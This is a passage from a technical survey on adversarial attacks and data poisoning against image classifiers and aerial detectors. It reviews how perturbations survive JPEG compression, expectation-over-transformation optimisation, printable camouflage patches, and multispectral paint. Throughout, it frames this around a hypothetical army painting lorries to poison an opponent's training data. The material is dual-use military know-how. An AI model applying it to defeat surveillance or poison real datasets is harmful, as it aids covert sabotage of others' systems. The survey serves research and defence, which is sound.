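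*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) tested JPEG compression on images perturbed with the fast method, using a network called OverFeat. The network gave its top label for clean images an average probability of 0.6. A perturbation of one grey level cut that label's probability to below 0.15, and JPEG compression at quality 75 raised it to just over 0.4. In one case, the probability that a picture showed an agama, a kind of lizard, fell from 0.99 to 0.00006 and recovered to 0.96 after compression. With perturbations of 5 or 10 grey levels, compression hardly helped.

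Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would restore the correct classification. They took the changes JPEG had made to each perturbed image, shuffled them among the pixels, and added them back. The network still misclassified the images, so the recovery at ε of 1 came from the way JPEG arranges its changes. The researchers say they do not yet understand why JPEG reverses small perturbations.

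Other evasion tests had similar results. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) found that JPEG easily removes the perturbations of DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters a classifier's output. Saving uncompressed images at quality 100, which discards almost nothing, gave the steepest improvement. Stronger compression helped until its own artefacts began to cause classification errors. *Shield* (2018) also recovered much of the lost accuracy with mild JPEG. Heavier JPEG recovered more but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images.

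*Local Gradients Smoothing*, however, found that JPEG compression is not very effective against adversarial patches, which are visible and confined to one area. A patch can use the full range from black to white, so the waves JPEG breaks it into are strong enough to survive rounding. In this respect, a painted vehicle is more like a patch than an invisible perturbation, at least when the camera is close.

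### Training on compressed poisons

Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, studied poisons that people add to their own pictures to stop others from copying them. Textual inversion teaches an image generator a new object from a few photographs. It trains only one new "word", a list of numbers that stands for the object in a text prompt, and leaves the generator unchanged. The poison makes this training fail, so the generator draws something else.

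The generated pictures were scored by their similarity to clean photographs of the object. The score was 0.46 after training on clean photographs and averaged 0.21 after training on photographs with six kinds of poison. Compressing the poisoned photographs as JPEGs at quality 25 raised the average to 0.37, recovering nearly two thirds of the loss. The same compression lowered the score for clean photographs by only 0.01.

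Styborski and colleagues explain that these poisons lie mostly in fine, high-frequency detail, which JPEG rounds away. A plot of the pixel changes for one poison shows this indirectly. Before compression, the changes form two clusters, one positive and one negative, because the optimisation pushes pixels towards their limits in both directions. After compression, they form a single bell curve, and the researchers conclude that random errors have replaced the designed signal. That is perhaps a little too strong, because 0.37 is still below the 0.45 that compressed clean photographs reached. They closed the gap only by also limiting training to noisier versions of the pictures and to the region containing the object.

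*JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reports a similar weakness in perturbations meant to protect photographs from editing. These perturbations don't involve training, so they are closer to evasion than to poisoning.

A newer poison, from *DP2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), fared much better. It is meant to stop someone from collecting a person's private photographs and using them to fine-tune a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to identify that person in new ones. The owner perturbs the photographs before they are collected, with ε at 8. A low identification rate means that the poison works. The table gives the rates for photographs that each show one person, with simple instructions.

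| What happened to the training photographs | Test cases in which the model identified the person |
|---|---|
| No poison | 94.00% |
| Poison, no processing | 2.14% |
| Poison, then resizing | 3.33% |
| Poison, then mild blur (3 by 3 pixels) | 15.20% |
| Poison, then JPEG at quality 75 | 16.50% |
| Poison, then weaker noise | 20.09% |
| Poison, then stronger noise | 15.00% |
| Poison, then JPEG at quality 50 | 24.40% |
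| Poison, then stronger blur (5 by 5 pixels) | 32.40% |

After JPEG compression at quality 50, the poison kept about three quarters of its effect. For the other six kinds of photograph, such as those of couples or colleagues, identification rates after the same compression ranged from 3.67% to 28.50%. The weaker noise did more damage here than the stronger noise, so differences of a few points mean little.

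Of the operations in the table, blur weakened the perturbation most, as expected for one that depends on fine detail. But the 32.40% may overstate the damage. Miao and colleagues noticed that after heavy blur, the fine-tuned model tended to repeat what it had memorised regardless of the image, so some of its correct answers may not have depended much on recognising a face.

The model identified the person 2.14% of the time when every training photograph was perturbed, and 50.69% of the time when a fifth of the photographs were clean. A poison that aims to stop a model from learning has to cover nearly all of its training data, and an attacker with forty lorries cannot paint every vehicle in the other side's archive.

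Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, needed far fewer poisons for a purpose much closer to that of the lorries. They perturbed pictures of one subject, such as a low-fuel warning light, so that their features matched those of another, such as a check-engine light. Each picture kept a correct caption. This is also feature collision, with ε at 8, but they tested it on 200 new pictures of the second subject instead of one chosen image. With 50 poisons added to 3,500 clean examples, the model mistook the engine light for the fuel light over 80% of the time. In a similar task with photographs of two politicians, it made the intended mistake over 95% of the time.

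They then compressed every training image with JPEG, and the attack remained effective in three of four tasks. When they included an imitation of JPEG in the optimisation, success rose in most of the tests. The part of the model that computes image features stayed frozen during training throughout, which favoured the attacker. The collision had to survive only the compression, not the relearning of features that defeated the single poison of Shafahi and colleagues.

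Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Image May be Dangerous*, also report that their attack resists JPEG compression and noise. They poisoned the training data of an image search engine so that one particular clean picture, used as a search query, would return images of the wrong class. They applied the compression and noise only to the query picture, not to the poisoned training images. For one type of search model, the attack's success rate went from 69% to 65% with JPEG at quality 85 and to 70% with noise. For another, it went from 76% to 77% with JPEG and to 81% with noise.

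This suggests that mild compression and noise in the target picture matter much less than mirroring it, which almost completely defeated feature collision in the tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues. The evidence does not show whether a poison survives processing.

### Why some poisons survive and others do not

Perturbation size explains much of the evasion evidence but little of the difference between these poisons. DP2-VL and Shadowcast both used an ε of 8, and neither lost its effect altogether. The compression strength did differ, since quality 25, which worked well in the textual inversion experiments, discards much more than the 50 and 75 used on DP2-VL.

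Frequency content matters more. The clearest evidence comes from unlearnable data, where the owner perturbs a whole training set so that a model trained on it does badly on clean images. The perturbation gives each class a pattern that is easier to learn than the real objects, so the model learns little besides the pattern. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) cites *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) as showing that JPEG compression is an effective remedy. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) confirms this for four methods, including its own, with JPEG raising the trained models' accuracy by 38% on average.

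Later methods largely withstand JPEG compression. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* builds its perturbations with a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values. Its method and one earlier one stayed robust at JPEG qualities from 90 down to 10. The suggested reason is that patterns simple enough for a linear classifier to separate are more fundamental, and so harder to remove. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) kept CIFAR-10 accuracy near chance across most of the same range, with ε at 8 and a network pretrained on ImageNet. Its effect weakened at quality 10, where the images are visibly damaged. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) spreads the perturbation over both coarse and fine detail, so that a filter that removes one part leaves the other.

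A perturbation can also be hidden in an image's colour, but it is easy to remove. JPEG usually stores colour at lower resolution than brightness, and converting an image to greyscale removes colour differences altogether. The conversion leaves a perturbation in brightness unchanged. An attacker targeting satellite images would have to rely on brightness anyway, because the satellite's colour pixels are coarse.

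What the perturbation has to do also matters. Unlearnable data works if the model learns any pattern that goes with the label, and the pattern is in every image, so a weakened version may be enough. An attack like Shadowcast is more fragile because it has to shift the features of a few dozen images towards one particular subject. Feature collision against a network that retrains all its layers is even more fragile. Robust unlearnable data is therefore weak evidence that a targeted poison would survive the same compression.

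Attackers benefit from knowing in advance how an image will be processed. Optimising a perturbation requires calculating how each small change to a pixel alters the result, but the rounding in JPEG compression erases most small changes. Researchers therefore replace the rounding with a smooth approximation. This "differentiable JPEG" improved Shadowcast in most tests and made the method in *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* substantially more robust. *Local Gradients Smoothing* found a similar effect for patches. JPEG became far less useful against them once the attacker optimised with the defence in mind.

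Miao and colleagues randomly blurred, resized, cropped and partly covered their images, or added noise, while computing the perturbation. Resizing hardly weakened the resulting poison, but blur still did more damage than any of the other operations. They did not include JPEG compression, yet the poison resisted it fairly well, probably because a perturbation that survives some blur has less of its strength in the finest detail.

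The poison was also less resistant to processing that regenerated the image. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, raised the identification rate to 28.15% in its milder setting.

### Satellite compression and the missing camera

Satellite suppliers often use JPEG 2000. Unlike the JPEG of phones and websites, it applies a wavelet transform across a whole image or a large tile, which separates coarse from fine detail and avoids the visible edges that JPEG leaves between blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, compared the two formats on evasion attacks, at matched levels of image quality and at maximum compression. JPEG 2000 reduced the adversarial noise more, which they attribute to its higher compression with less distortion and to the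 absence of block edges.

Compression probably affects a painted poison less than Aydemir and colleagues' result suggests. Airbus' lossless files keep every pixel value, and its lossy files discard much less than a consumer JPEG at quality 25. Aydemir and colleagues tested networks that were already trained, so their result does not show what a model would learn from images compressed this way. A satellite may also compress its data before sending them to the ground, which adds a loss that the attacker cannot easily inspect or copy. If the defender then saves the images as ordinary JPEG files for training, the tests on consumer JPEGs apply too.

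A more serious limitation is that all these experiments, except the print-and-photograph test, start with a perfect copy of the perturbation, because the attacker sets each pixel in the file. Optics and air have not degraded the pattern, and it lines up exactly with the pixel grid. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, but the experimenter chooses by how much, and in DP2-VL the image was then returned to its original size.

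The print-and-photograph test includes a lens and a sensor, but the photographs were taken at close range, and the software used codes at the corners to locate each image exactly. Such codes can't be relied on to be present around a lorry in an aerial image. The test also used a network that had already been trained, so it doesn't show whether a poison would survive photography and affect training.

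In a satellite image at 30 cm per pixel, only 0.15 of a level remained of the roof panel's faint random changes. Dziugaite and colleagues found that ordinary JPEG compression undid most of the effect of a change more than six times as large. In a picture from a low drone, about 4.5 levels remained before blur and noise, close to the 5 levels that JPEG at quality 75 could hardly reverse. The file experiments are therefore a much better guide to drone pictures than to satellite ones.

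## Optimising for many viewing conditions, tested in rendered scenes

The paint on a lorry stays the same while the camera's height and angle, the sun and the haze change from one photograph to the next. In 2017 researchers argued over whether any adversarial pattern made for evasion could keep working through such changes. A method called expectation over transformation settled most of the argument. A painted poison would need a similar method, but expectation over transformation is much harder to apply to a poison.

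### The dispute of 2017

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, asked whether a self-driving car would misread a doctored stop sign. They perturbed 100 photographs of stop signs to hide the signs from YOLO, a detector that draws boxes around objects in a picture and names them. They also perturbed 30 photographs using a separate sign classifier. Then they printed everything on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances.

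| Pattern designed against | Distance | Clean signs recognised | Perturbed signs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO, iterative method | 0.5 m | 65% | 29% |
| YOLO, iterative method | 1.5 m | 28% | 27% |
| Sign classifier, fast method | 0.5 m | 67% | 47% |
| Sign classifier, fast method | 1.5 m | 30% | 7% |

The iterative pattern hid more than half of the signs at half a metre but almost none at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the pattern's fine detail, which the camera did not record from further away. They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. The detector rarely made mistakes. In the clearest case, it classified the sign as a sports ball in two frames of the video. A car takes many frames, so a majority vote across them would correct such errors.

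The pattern designed against the classifier, in contrast, worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its being coarser, and say that each pattern has a distance at which it works best. That fits the optics, but the evidence is limited. With 30 signs, the percentages come to 14 of 20 perturbed signs recognised at the short distance and 2 of 9 at the longer one.

They ended by asking whether anyone could build a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions, which would make the threat real. Without one, they thought adversarial examples might remain a curiosity.

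Athalye (2017) replied within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreeing that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. A classifier took his altered picture of a cat for a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the right answer. When he optimised the picture over many random rescalings at once, it fooled the classifier at every scale he wanted. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the optimisation made the picture robust to those too.

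Adversarial examples fooled classifiers a little earlier than they fooled detectors. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) appeared in October, and by December *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) claimed the first examples that fooled detectors.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the general method. The attacker looks for an altered texture x′ that solves

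$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^{adv} \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\,\big\|LAB(t(x')) - LAB(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

Here t is one way of turning a texture into a picture, with a particular angle, distance, lighting and noise. It corresponds to the imaging chain g under one set of conditions c. T is the range of conditions the attacker expects, with a probability for each, and E is the average over draws from T. P is the probability the classifier gives the wrong class yᵃᵈᵛ, so the first term rewards textures that produce the wrong answer under most conditions.

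The second term limits how different the altered texture looks from the original x, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives this term. The difference is measured in LAB, a colour scale on which colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people. The formula compares the two textures after the transformation because that is how people see them.

A program samples a batch of viewing conditions, renders the object under each, and calculates how a small change at each point of the texture would alter the average result across the batch. It then adjusts the texture and repeats the process with a new batch. For a solid object in a given pose, each image pixel is a weighted sum of points on the texture plus a constant, so the program can calculate how changing the texture would change each pixel.

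Athalye and colleagues first optimised 1,000 flat images for many viewing conditions. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer for 96.4% of random views. They then tested ten rendered 3D objects, with twenty wrong classes for each. The average fell to 83.4%, and some combinations of object and class scored far lower.

Finally they printed a turtle and a baseball in coloured plastic and took 100 photographs of each while walking around them. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. It called the baseball an espresso in 59 and got it right in 10. Its other wrong answers were often close to the one they had chosen, such as revolver or holster instead of rifle.

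A physical object can therefore fool a classifier from many angles, which refutes the stronger conclusion that Lu and colleagues drew. The turtle does not settle whether an object can do so over a wide range of distances. The simulated camera distance used to design it ranged only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled theirs. A drone also triples its distance when it climbs from 40 to 120 metres.

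Satellites are easier in this respect because their height hardly changes. Czaja and colleagues point out that an attacker can also know a good deal in advance about the viewing geometry and the materials on the ground. But a steep tilt of the satellite can more than double the width that each pixel covers on the ground.

Making a texture robust over a wider range T generally requires a larger change to it. In Athalye and colleagues' experiments, the average visible change was about a hundred times as large for the solid objects as for the flat pictures. They give no guarantee for conditions outside T, and they note that no solution exists for some choices of T, such as a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. A similar case arises naturally when a lorry fills a fifth of a pixel in a satellite image.

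### What printable colours and smoothness cost

Designers of physical patterns usually add two penalties to the average. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, minimised

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

to hide aircraft from a detector. L_obj is the highest objectness score in the picture, the detector's confidence that a box contains any object at all. L_nps is the non-printability score and L_tv the total variation, the same two penalties that Du and colleagues used. The weights α and β set how much hiding power the designer will give up for a pattern that a printer can reproduce.

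Limiting a texture to printable colours rules out strong colours, which seem to be the ones optimisation most often produces. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, found that textures optimised without constraints tend towards the most saturated colours a screen can show, whatever the random starting texture. When Adhikari and colleagues used a separate penalty to make a patch less colourful, the patch lost most of its effect.

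The score is only a penalty, so the program can still pick an unprintable colour where the gain is large enough, and the printer will then substitute another. The score also does not cover fading, dirt or evening light. Athalye and colleagues did not use it. They treated colour error as another random condition and multiplied each colour by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 during optimisation. This suited their 3D printer, whose colours varied from one print to the next. Newer work, such as *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), starts from measurements of real inks. That paper concerns cameras that look almost straight down.

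Total variation, in its usual form, is

$$TV = \sum_{u,v} \sqrt{(p_{u,v} - p_{u+1,v})^2 + (p_{u,v} - p_{u,v+1})^2}$$

where p is the colour of the cell at position (u, v). It adds up the steps between neighbouring cells. On the car-roof panel of Du and colleagues, which is 200 cells long, stripes one cell wide that alternate between +8 and −8 levels take a step of 16 at every cell. A single smooth wave of the same height takes an average step of 0.16, so its penalty is a hundred times smaller.

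The pattern therefore loses fine detail. This makes no difference from orbit, because the telescope removes that detail anyway, but a camera on a low drone could have recorded it. The penalty does not account for the camera's height or lens, so it is at best a rough substitute for simulating the actual camera.

Both penalties may weaken a poison more than an evasion pattern. To hide an aircraft, an evasion pattern only has to push one score below a threshold. Feature collision has to bring many features close to those of a particular target, while the penalties limit the colours and detail it can use.

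### Why the average is harder to compute for a poison

Evasion lets the attacker average over viewing conditions with the model held still. In poisoning, the model is itself a product of the photographs. Written in the same style, the problem of the army with the painted lorries would be

$$\min_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{c_0,\,c_1,\dots,c_n,\,\omega}\Big[L\big(F(x^t(c_0), \theta),\, y^{adv}\big)\Big] \quad \text{with} \quad \theta = \mathrm{Train}_{\omega}\big(D,\; g(s,c_1),\dots,g(s,c_n)\big)$$

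Here s is the paint pattern, and c₁ to cₙ are the viewing conditions in the n photographs of painted lorries that reach the training set. D is the set of all the defender's other images, ω represents the random elements of training, such as the starting weights, and xᵗ(c₀) is the later photograph of the rocket launcher. This is the two-level problem of digital poisoning, averaged over weather, camera and the randomness in training.

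Computing time is the most obvious difficulty. For evasion, each sample of the viewing conditions requires rendering one picture and passing it through a fixed network. Athalye and colleagues used 40 pictures per step and reused many of them. Even so, Adhikari and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one graphics card for a single patch. For a poison, each sample requires a whole set of photographs and a training run on them. Huang and colleagues shortened the training run to two steps on each of 24 surrogate models. With 40 samples, each small change to the paint pattern would still require 960 of these short training runs.

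More computers would help with the computation, but the army would still lack information that Athalye and colleagues had. They knew the classifier exactly and had to guess only the viewing conditions. The army has to guess the viewing conditions, the architecture, the other training images and which photographs the analysts will keep. If it is wrong about the haze, its surrogate models train on the wrong pictures. Even accurate pictures won't have the intended effect if it is wrong about the architecture.

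There is also a limit that comes from averaging itself. Suppose the army uses feature collision and wants the features f(p) of a photographed lorry to match the features f(t) of a photographed launcher. If the two photographs vary independently, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(p) - f(t)\|_2^2 = \|m_p - m_t\|_2^2 + V_p + V_t$$

where m_p and m_t are the average features of the two vehicles and V_p and V_t measure how widely the features scatter from one photograph to the next. Paint can move m_p and perhaps reduce V_p. It cannot touch V_t, which depends on the launcher and on the weather when someone photographs it. In the attack of Shafahi and colleagues both pictures were fixed files, so both scatter terms were zero and the poison could land almost exactly on the target. With photographs, a gap would remain even if the averages matched perfectly.

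A painted poison may still be possible. The boundary only has to move past most pictures of the launcher, and out of many lorry photographs, a few may fall close to those pictures. Shadowcast made a model confuse two subjects in 200 new pictures, so a poison aimed at a whole subject can tolerate some scatter. But Shadowcast edited each file separately, while the army has to use one coat of paint for every photograph of a given lorry.

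Digital poisoning has come closest to expectation over transformation in an experiment by Geiping and colleagues, who added flips and crops to their optimisation and recovered most of the lost success. Their program could measure how the poison performed on each surrogate model, but an army waiting for months has no such feedback from the real model.

### Simulated patches in satellite and drone pictures

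All the overhead simulations test evasion, but they show how much optimising over many conditions helps. Czaja and colleagues optimised over real conditions rather than invented ones, using satellite photographs of the same site on different days. Their program searched for one square patch that would make a classifier assign a chosen wrong class to every photograph used in the optimisation. With one photograph, patches 30, 40 and 50 metres wide succeeded 11.9%, 15.5% and 19.2% of the time, and with four photographs these rates nearly tripled.

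These rates are probably inflated. Czaja and colleagues measured success over each whole series, including the photographs that the program had used to design the patch, and some series may have had only eight photographs. They also left out cloudy scenes, steep viewing angles and any picture taken with the sun less than 60 degrees above the horizon. They report no comparison with a plain or random square. The 50-metre patch designed on one photograph caused some error in 50.8% of cases but the chosen error in only 19.2%, so many of the errors may come just from covering the middle of the scene.

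Adhikari and colleagues did include that comparison. They pasted patches onto aircraft in pictures from DOTA, a public collection of aerial and satellite images, and tested a version of YOLO trained on the same collection. They measured average precision, which combines how many of the aircraft the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. They counted its detections in the untouched pictures as correct, so its average precision without patches was 100%.

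A patch covering 1% of the box around the aircraft, a tenth of its width and a tenth of its length, cut average precision to 37.8%. Random noise of the same size cut it only to 94.0%, so nearly all the effect came from the patch's design. A patch with four times the area cut average precision to 5.6%, but random noise of that size also cut it to 52.3%. The larger patch had less effect beside the aircraft than on top of it, leaving average precision at 83.3%, compared with 99.0% for noise.

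Aerial pictures have no natural "up", so the program rotated the patches through all 360 degrees. The finished designs were mostly circular, which shows that averaging over conditions removes whatever works at only one angle. Changing the scale reduced the patches' effectiveness more. When Adhikari and colleagues shrank the large patch to the size of the small one, its advantage over noise dropped from 47 points to 23.6.

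They never printed a patch, though they expected a printed one to behave much like the simulated one. On an aircraft whose bounding box is 100 pixels wide, the small patch is 10 pixels wide. At that size the lens would blur a real patch heavily into its surroundings, but their simulated conditions (scaling, rotation, noise and contrast) did not include blur.

### Painting a whole vehicle

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues ran the experiment most similar to the painted lorry. They covered three-dimensional models of cars and other small vehicles with optimised textures and placed them in overhead scenes. They optimised the textures using a simple renderer that lets a program trace the effect of each point of paint. It drew the vehicles at four times the final size, averaged the pixels down and blurred the result to match real aerial photographs. The averaging and blurring imitate two of the main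 losses in a camera. For testing, they also used Blender, a more realistic renderer that they had not used for optimisation.

They then added limits that a painter would face. The texture had to consist of blocks about 15 cm wide, use only five colours, or leave the windows and some other parts bare. Success here means the share of previously detected vehicles that a detector now missed, minus any it newly detected, averaged over three detectors.

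| Texture | Success in the renderer used for optimising | Success in Blender |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 95.77% | 70.02% |
| Blocks | 94.75% | 63.83% |
| Some parts left bare | 75.76% | 44.43% |
| Blocks, colours chosen by the program, parts left bare | 68.39% | 42.15% |
| Blocks, fixed colours, parts left bare | 12.70% | 44.64% |
| Random blocks in fixed colours, nothing left bare | 3.16% | 20.24% |

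All the limits together cut success in Blender from 70.02% to 44.64%, but leaving parts bare accounts for the whole drop by itself. Coarse blocks lower success by only about 6 points. This small effect fits the optics, because the aerial photographs behind these scenes have pixels 12.5 cm wide, and detail much finer than a pixel would not reach the detector anyway. At 30 cm per pixel, each pixel would average four of these blocks together.

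The comparison with random paint is not quite fair, because the random texture also covered the windows. A random texture that left the same parts bare as the optimised paint did would probably have scored below 20.24%, which would make the optimised paint look better.

The 12.70% is harder to explain. A pattern normally does best in the renderer used to optimise it, but this one did more than three times as well in Blender. Random paint also did better there, rising from 3.16% to 20.24%. The detectors were trained only on pictures from the simple renderer, where they scored above 99% average precision on unpainted vehicles. In Blender they scored between 79% and 98%. So some of the success in Blender probably comes from detectors that were already less reliable on unfamiliar pictures, and that any odd paint could disrupt. On real photographs they did worse still, at 49% to 64%, while detectors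 of the same three designs trained on real photographs reached 80% to 96%. The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence about a detector in actual use.

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues plotted the features that one detector computed for plain vehicles, vehicles in unrestricted adversarial paint, and empty background. The painted vehicles lay between the other two groups and did not merge with the background. This is only suggestive, because such plots distort distances. But a feature collision requires the painted object's features to match the target's, and here the paint moved them only part of the way, even with every colour and surface available.

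Yeghiazaryan and colleagues also consider the car-roof patches of Du and colleagues too small to be effective at the resolution of their own pictures, which is more than twice as fine as the best commercial satellites offer.

### Fog, colour matching and other recent simulations

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, optimised fog instead of paint. Their method, FogFool, builds a cloudy texture by adding together six layers of smooth random noise, each half as strong and twice as fine as the one before. It then adjusts the texture until a classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. On two standard collections of overhead scenes, it succeeded 97.67% and 99.93% of the time when the attacker knew the classifier, and up to 83.74% when the fog was made using a different model. They also report that the fog resists JPEG compression and filtering.

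Broad, smooth shapes survive a camera best, and a pattern made mostly of them can make a classifier give a particular answer, which is useful for a painted poison. But the fog covers the whole scene, which is thousands of pixels, while a lorry seen from orbit covers a couple of hundred at most.

FogFool is also less physical than its name suggests. The program blends the fog into a finished image file:

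$$x^{adv} = \lambda_b F + (1 - \lambda_b)\,x$$

F is the fog layer, x is the clean picture and λ_b is the strength of the blend. The blend resembles the simple model of haze, but λ_b is the same everywhere, so the ground shows through equally under thick and thin fog, whereas real fog hides more of the ground where it is thicker. Nobody can arrange real fog in a computed shape over a chosen town, either.

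Other work tries to make a pasted patch look like part of the picture. Without adjustment, the patch keeps its own colours while its surroundings show that day's light, so the program optimises an image that no camera would record. Harmonisation adjusts the patch to match each background during design. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* cites a 2024 study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues that seeks this kind of visual consistency in remote-sensing scenes. Better matching would also make g more accurate for a poison, but only for the colour and light that the software models.

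*ColorFD* (2026) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the detector. It uses finite differences, repeatedly making a small change and measuring how the detector's output shifts. A poisoner could not do this with the victim's model, because that model does not exist until it has been trained on the photographs, and each trial would need a new training run.

### Patterns that people and programs notice

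A pattern strong enough to survive the camera is often easy to spot. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) trained a detector to find ten patches from earlier work, including some by Adhikari and colleagues, in satellite pictures. The detector's F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was 0.999 out of a maximum of 1.

He then designed 24 new patches to hide buses, cars, lorries and vans in drone pictures, and made most of them partly transparent, hoping they would be harder to notice. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's score from 0.55 to an average of 0.38. But a second detector, trained on ten of the 24, found the patches with an average score of 0.68, which is 24% higher than the score for the bare vehicles. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to find.

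The second detector nearly missed two black-and-white patches, which scored 0.13 and 0.12. One of them also hid vehicles best of all 24 patches. Van Etten suspects that the two differed too much in colour from the ten patches used for training. This may not be the whole reason, because two of those ten have "gray" in their names and the detector easily found several other grey patches. Whatever the reason, a defender may miss a style of pattern they have never encountered.

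In evasion, an obvious patch reveals the vehicle it is meant to hide. A poisoned object can be conspicuous, because its label stays correct however strange the paint, but the attacker risks an analyst leaving the picture out of the training set. The defender also has more time than in evasion, because the defender can search the archived pictures again whenever a better patch detector appears.

It is not known how often analysts would reject such pictures. Van Etten used "detectable" to mean detectable by a trained program, not by people, and he did not compare his patches with ordinary military camouflage, which is also meant to look odd. At 30 cm per pixel, a pattern on a lorry might pass for a tarpaulin or a load of timber. Some teams might welcome an unusual lorry, since varied examples tend to make a model more reliable.

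Still, the attacker has few patterns to choose from, because optics blur away faint, fine ones and bold, coarse ones are easier to notice. In Van Etten's tests, making a patch more transparent made it harder to notice but also less effective, even without the further weakening that a lens and the atmosphere would cause.

Evading detection can stop a poison from working. Adhikari and colleagues describe a routine in which a detector searches drone footage and passes its finds to a human operator, and they design patches to keep the detector from flagging aircraft to that operator. If the defender collects training pictures the same way, a lorry whose paint hides it from the detector is never labelled or added to the training set. A poison has to let the detector find the lorry and still change what a later model learns from it.

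### What rendering leaves out

Czaja and colleagues pasted their patch into finished photographs, which skips most of the imaging chain. The photographs contain real haze and blur, but neither affected the patch. Each pixel belongs entirely to either the patch or the scene, whereas in a real image the pixels along the patch's edge would mix the two. On an object a few pixels wide, most pixels lie along an edge.

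Rendering a whole vehicle is better because it includes shape, shadow and viewing angle. But Yeghiazaryan and colleagues describe no simulation of haze, satellite pan-sharpening or file compression, and their paint colours are defined in red, green and blue. A renderer using those colours cannot show how two paints that look alike would differ in a panchromatic band that extends into the near infrared. Gloss, dirt and badly matched paint also matter, and they vary between lorries.

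A pattern that does well on average in simulation can still fail in a particular scene. *AdvScene* (2026) makes this point about adversarial patches in general. Averaging over conditions and making the patch smooth and printable all improve the design, but the effect of a patch once placed also depends on the camera's path, the distance, the object's pose and its surroundings.

The largest gap in these simulations is that none of them tested an attack on training. Adhikari and colleagues state that they kept the detector's weights fixed and updated only the patch, and the other simulations also attacked finished models. Yet similar software could test a poison with modest effort. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues trained their own detectors on 30,000 rendered pictures and designed the paint only afterwards. The same program could have added correctly labelled painted vehicles to those pictures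 before training began.

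## Simulated tests on multispectral and radar sensors

The textures in those rendered scenes specified only red, green and blue values for each point. Some satellites record many more bands, and radar does not record colour at all. A design in red, green and blue therefore does not determine most of the data that these sensors add to the training set.

### Paint in thirteen bands

A multispectral sensor measures reflected light in several separate bands, often including infrared. In band k it records roughly

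$$b_k = \frac{\int \rho(\lambda)\,S_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda}{\int S_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda}$$

where ρ(λ) is the share of light that the paint reflects at wavelength λ and S_k is the sensor's sensitivity in that band. Choosing a colour on a screen fixes three such averages, and the chemistry of the pigment decides the rest.

Andrew Du, who led the car-roof study, and a partly different team dealt with this by measuring real paints. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021), Du, Law and colleagues attacked their own version of CloudScout, a small network designed for the European satellite PhiSat-1. The network decides on board which pictures are cloudy, and the satellite sends only the clear ones to the ground. The team looked for a pattern that would make the network classify a clear scene as cloudy.

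They scanned samples of 80 exterior paints with a spectrometer and averaged the readings over the 13 bands of Sentinel-2. Each pixel p of the pattern then had to be a mixture of those paints:

$$p = \sum_{q=1}^{80} w_q\,c_q, \qquad w_q \geq 0, \quad \sum_q w_q = 1$$

Here c_q holds the 13 values for paint q and w_q is that paint's share of the mixture. If no mixture is bright in blue and dark in the near infrared, the program cannot use that combination. Stirring paints together does not average their reflectances this neatly, but painting them side by side does if the sensor cannot separate the areas, which it could not do with pixels 20 metres wide.

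The team's decision to multiply each paint's reflectance by the spectrum of sunlight is more doubtful. The Sentinel-2 images they used already had the strength of sunlight divided out, so the paints and the scenes may not have been on quite the same scale.

The detector used three of the 13 bands, two at the blue end of the spectrum and one in the near infrared. It classified 95.07% of its test scenes correctly. The program designed each pattern on 2,000 clear scenes with random rotations, positions and noise, a form of expectation over transformation. The team then pasted the patterns into 400 other clear scenes.

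| Limits on the pattern | Clear scenes the detector called cloudy |
|---|---|
| No pattern | 0% |
| Any value in any band | 97% |
| Mixtures of the 80 paints | 88% |
| Mixtures close to a single paint | 81% |
| Close to a single paint, and resembling hills to the eye | 72% |
| Close to a single paint, and resembling desert to the eye | 63% |

Using real paints was a fairly mild restriction, possibly because white paint, like clouds, is bright in all three bands. The main results don't include a plain white square for comparison, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the optimisation.

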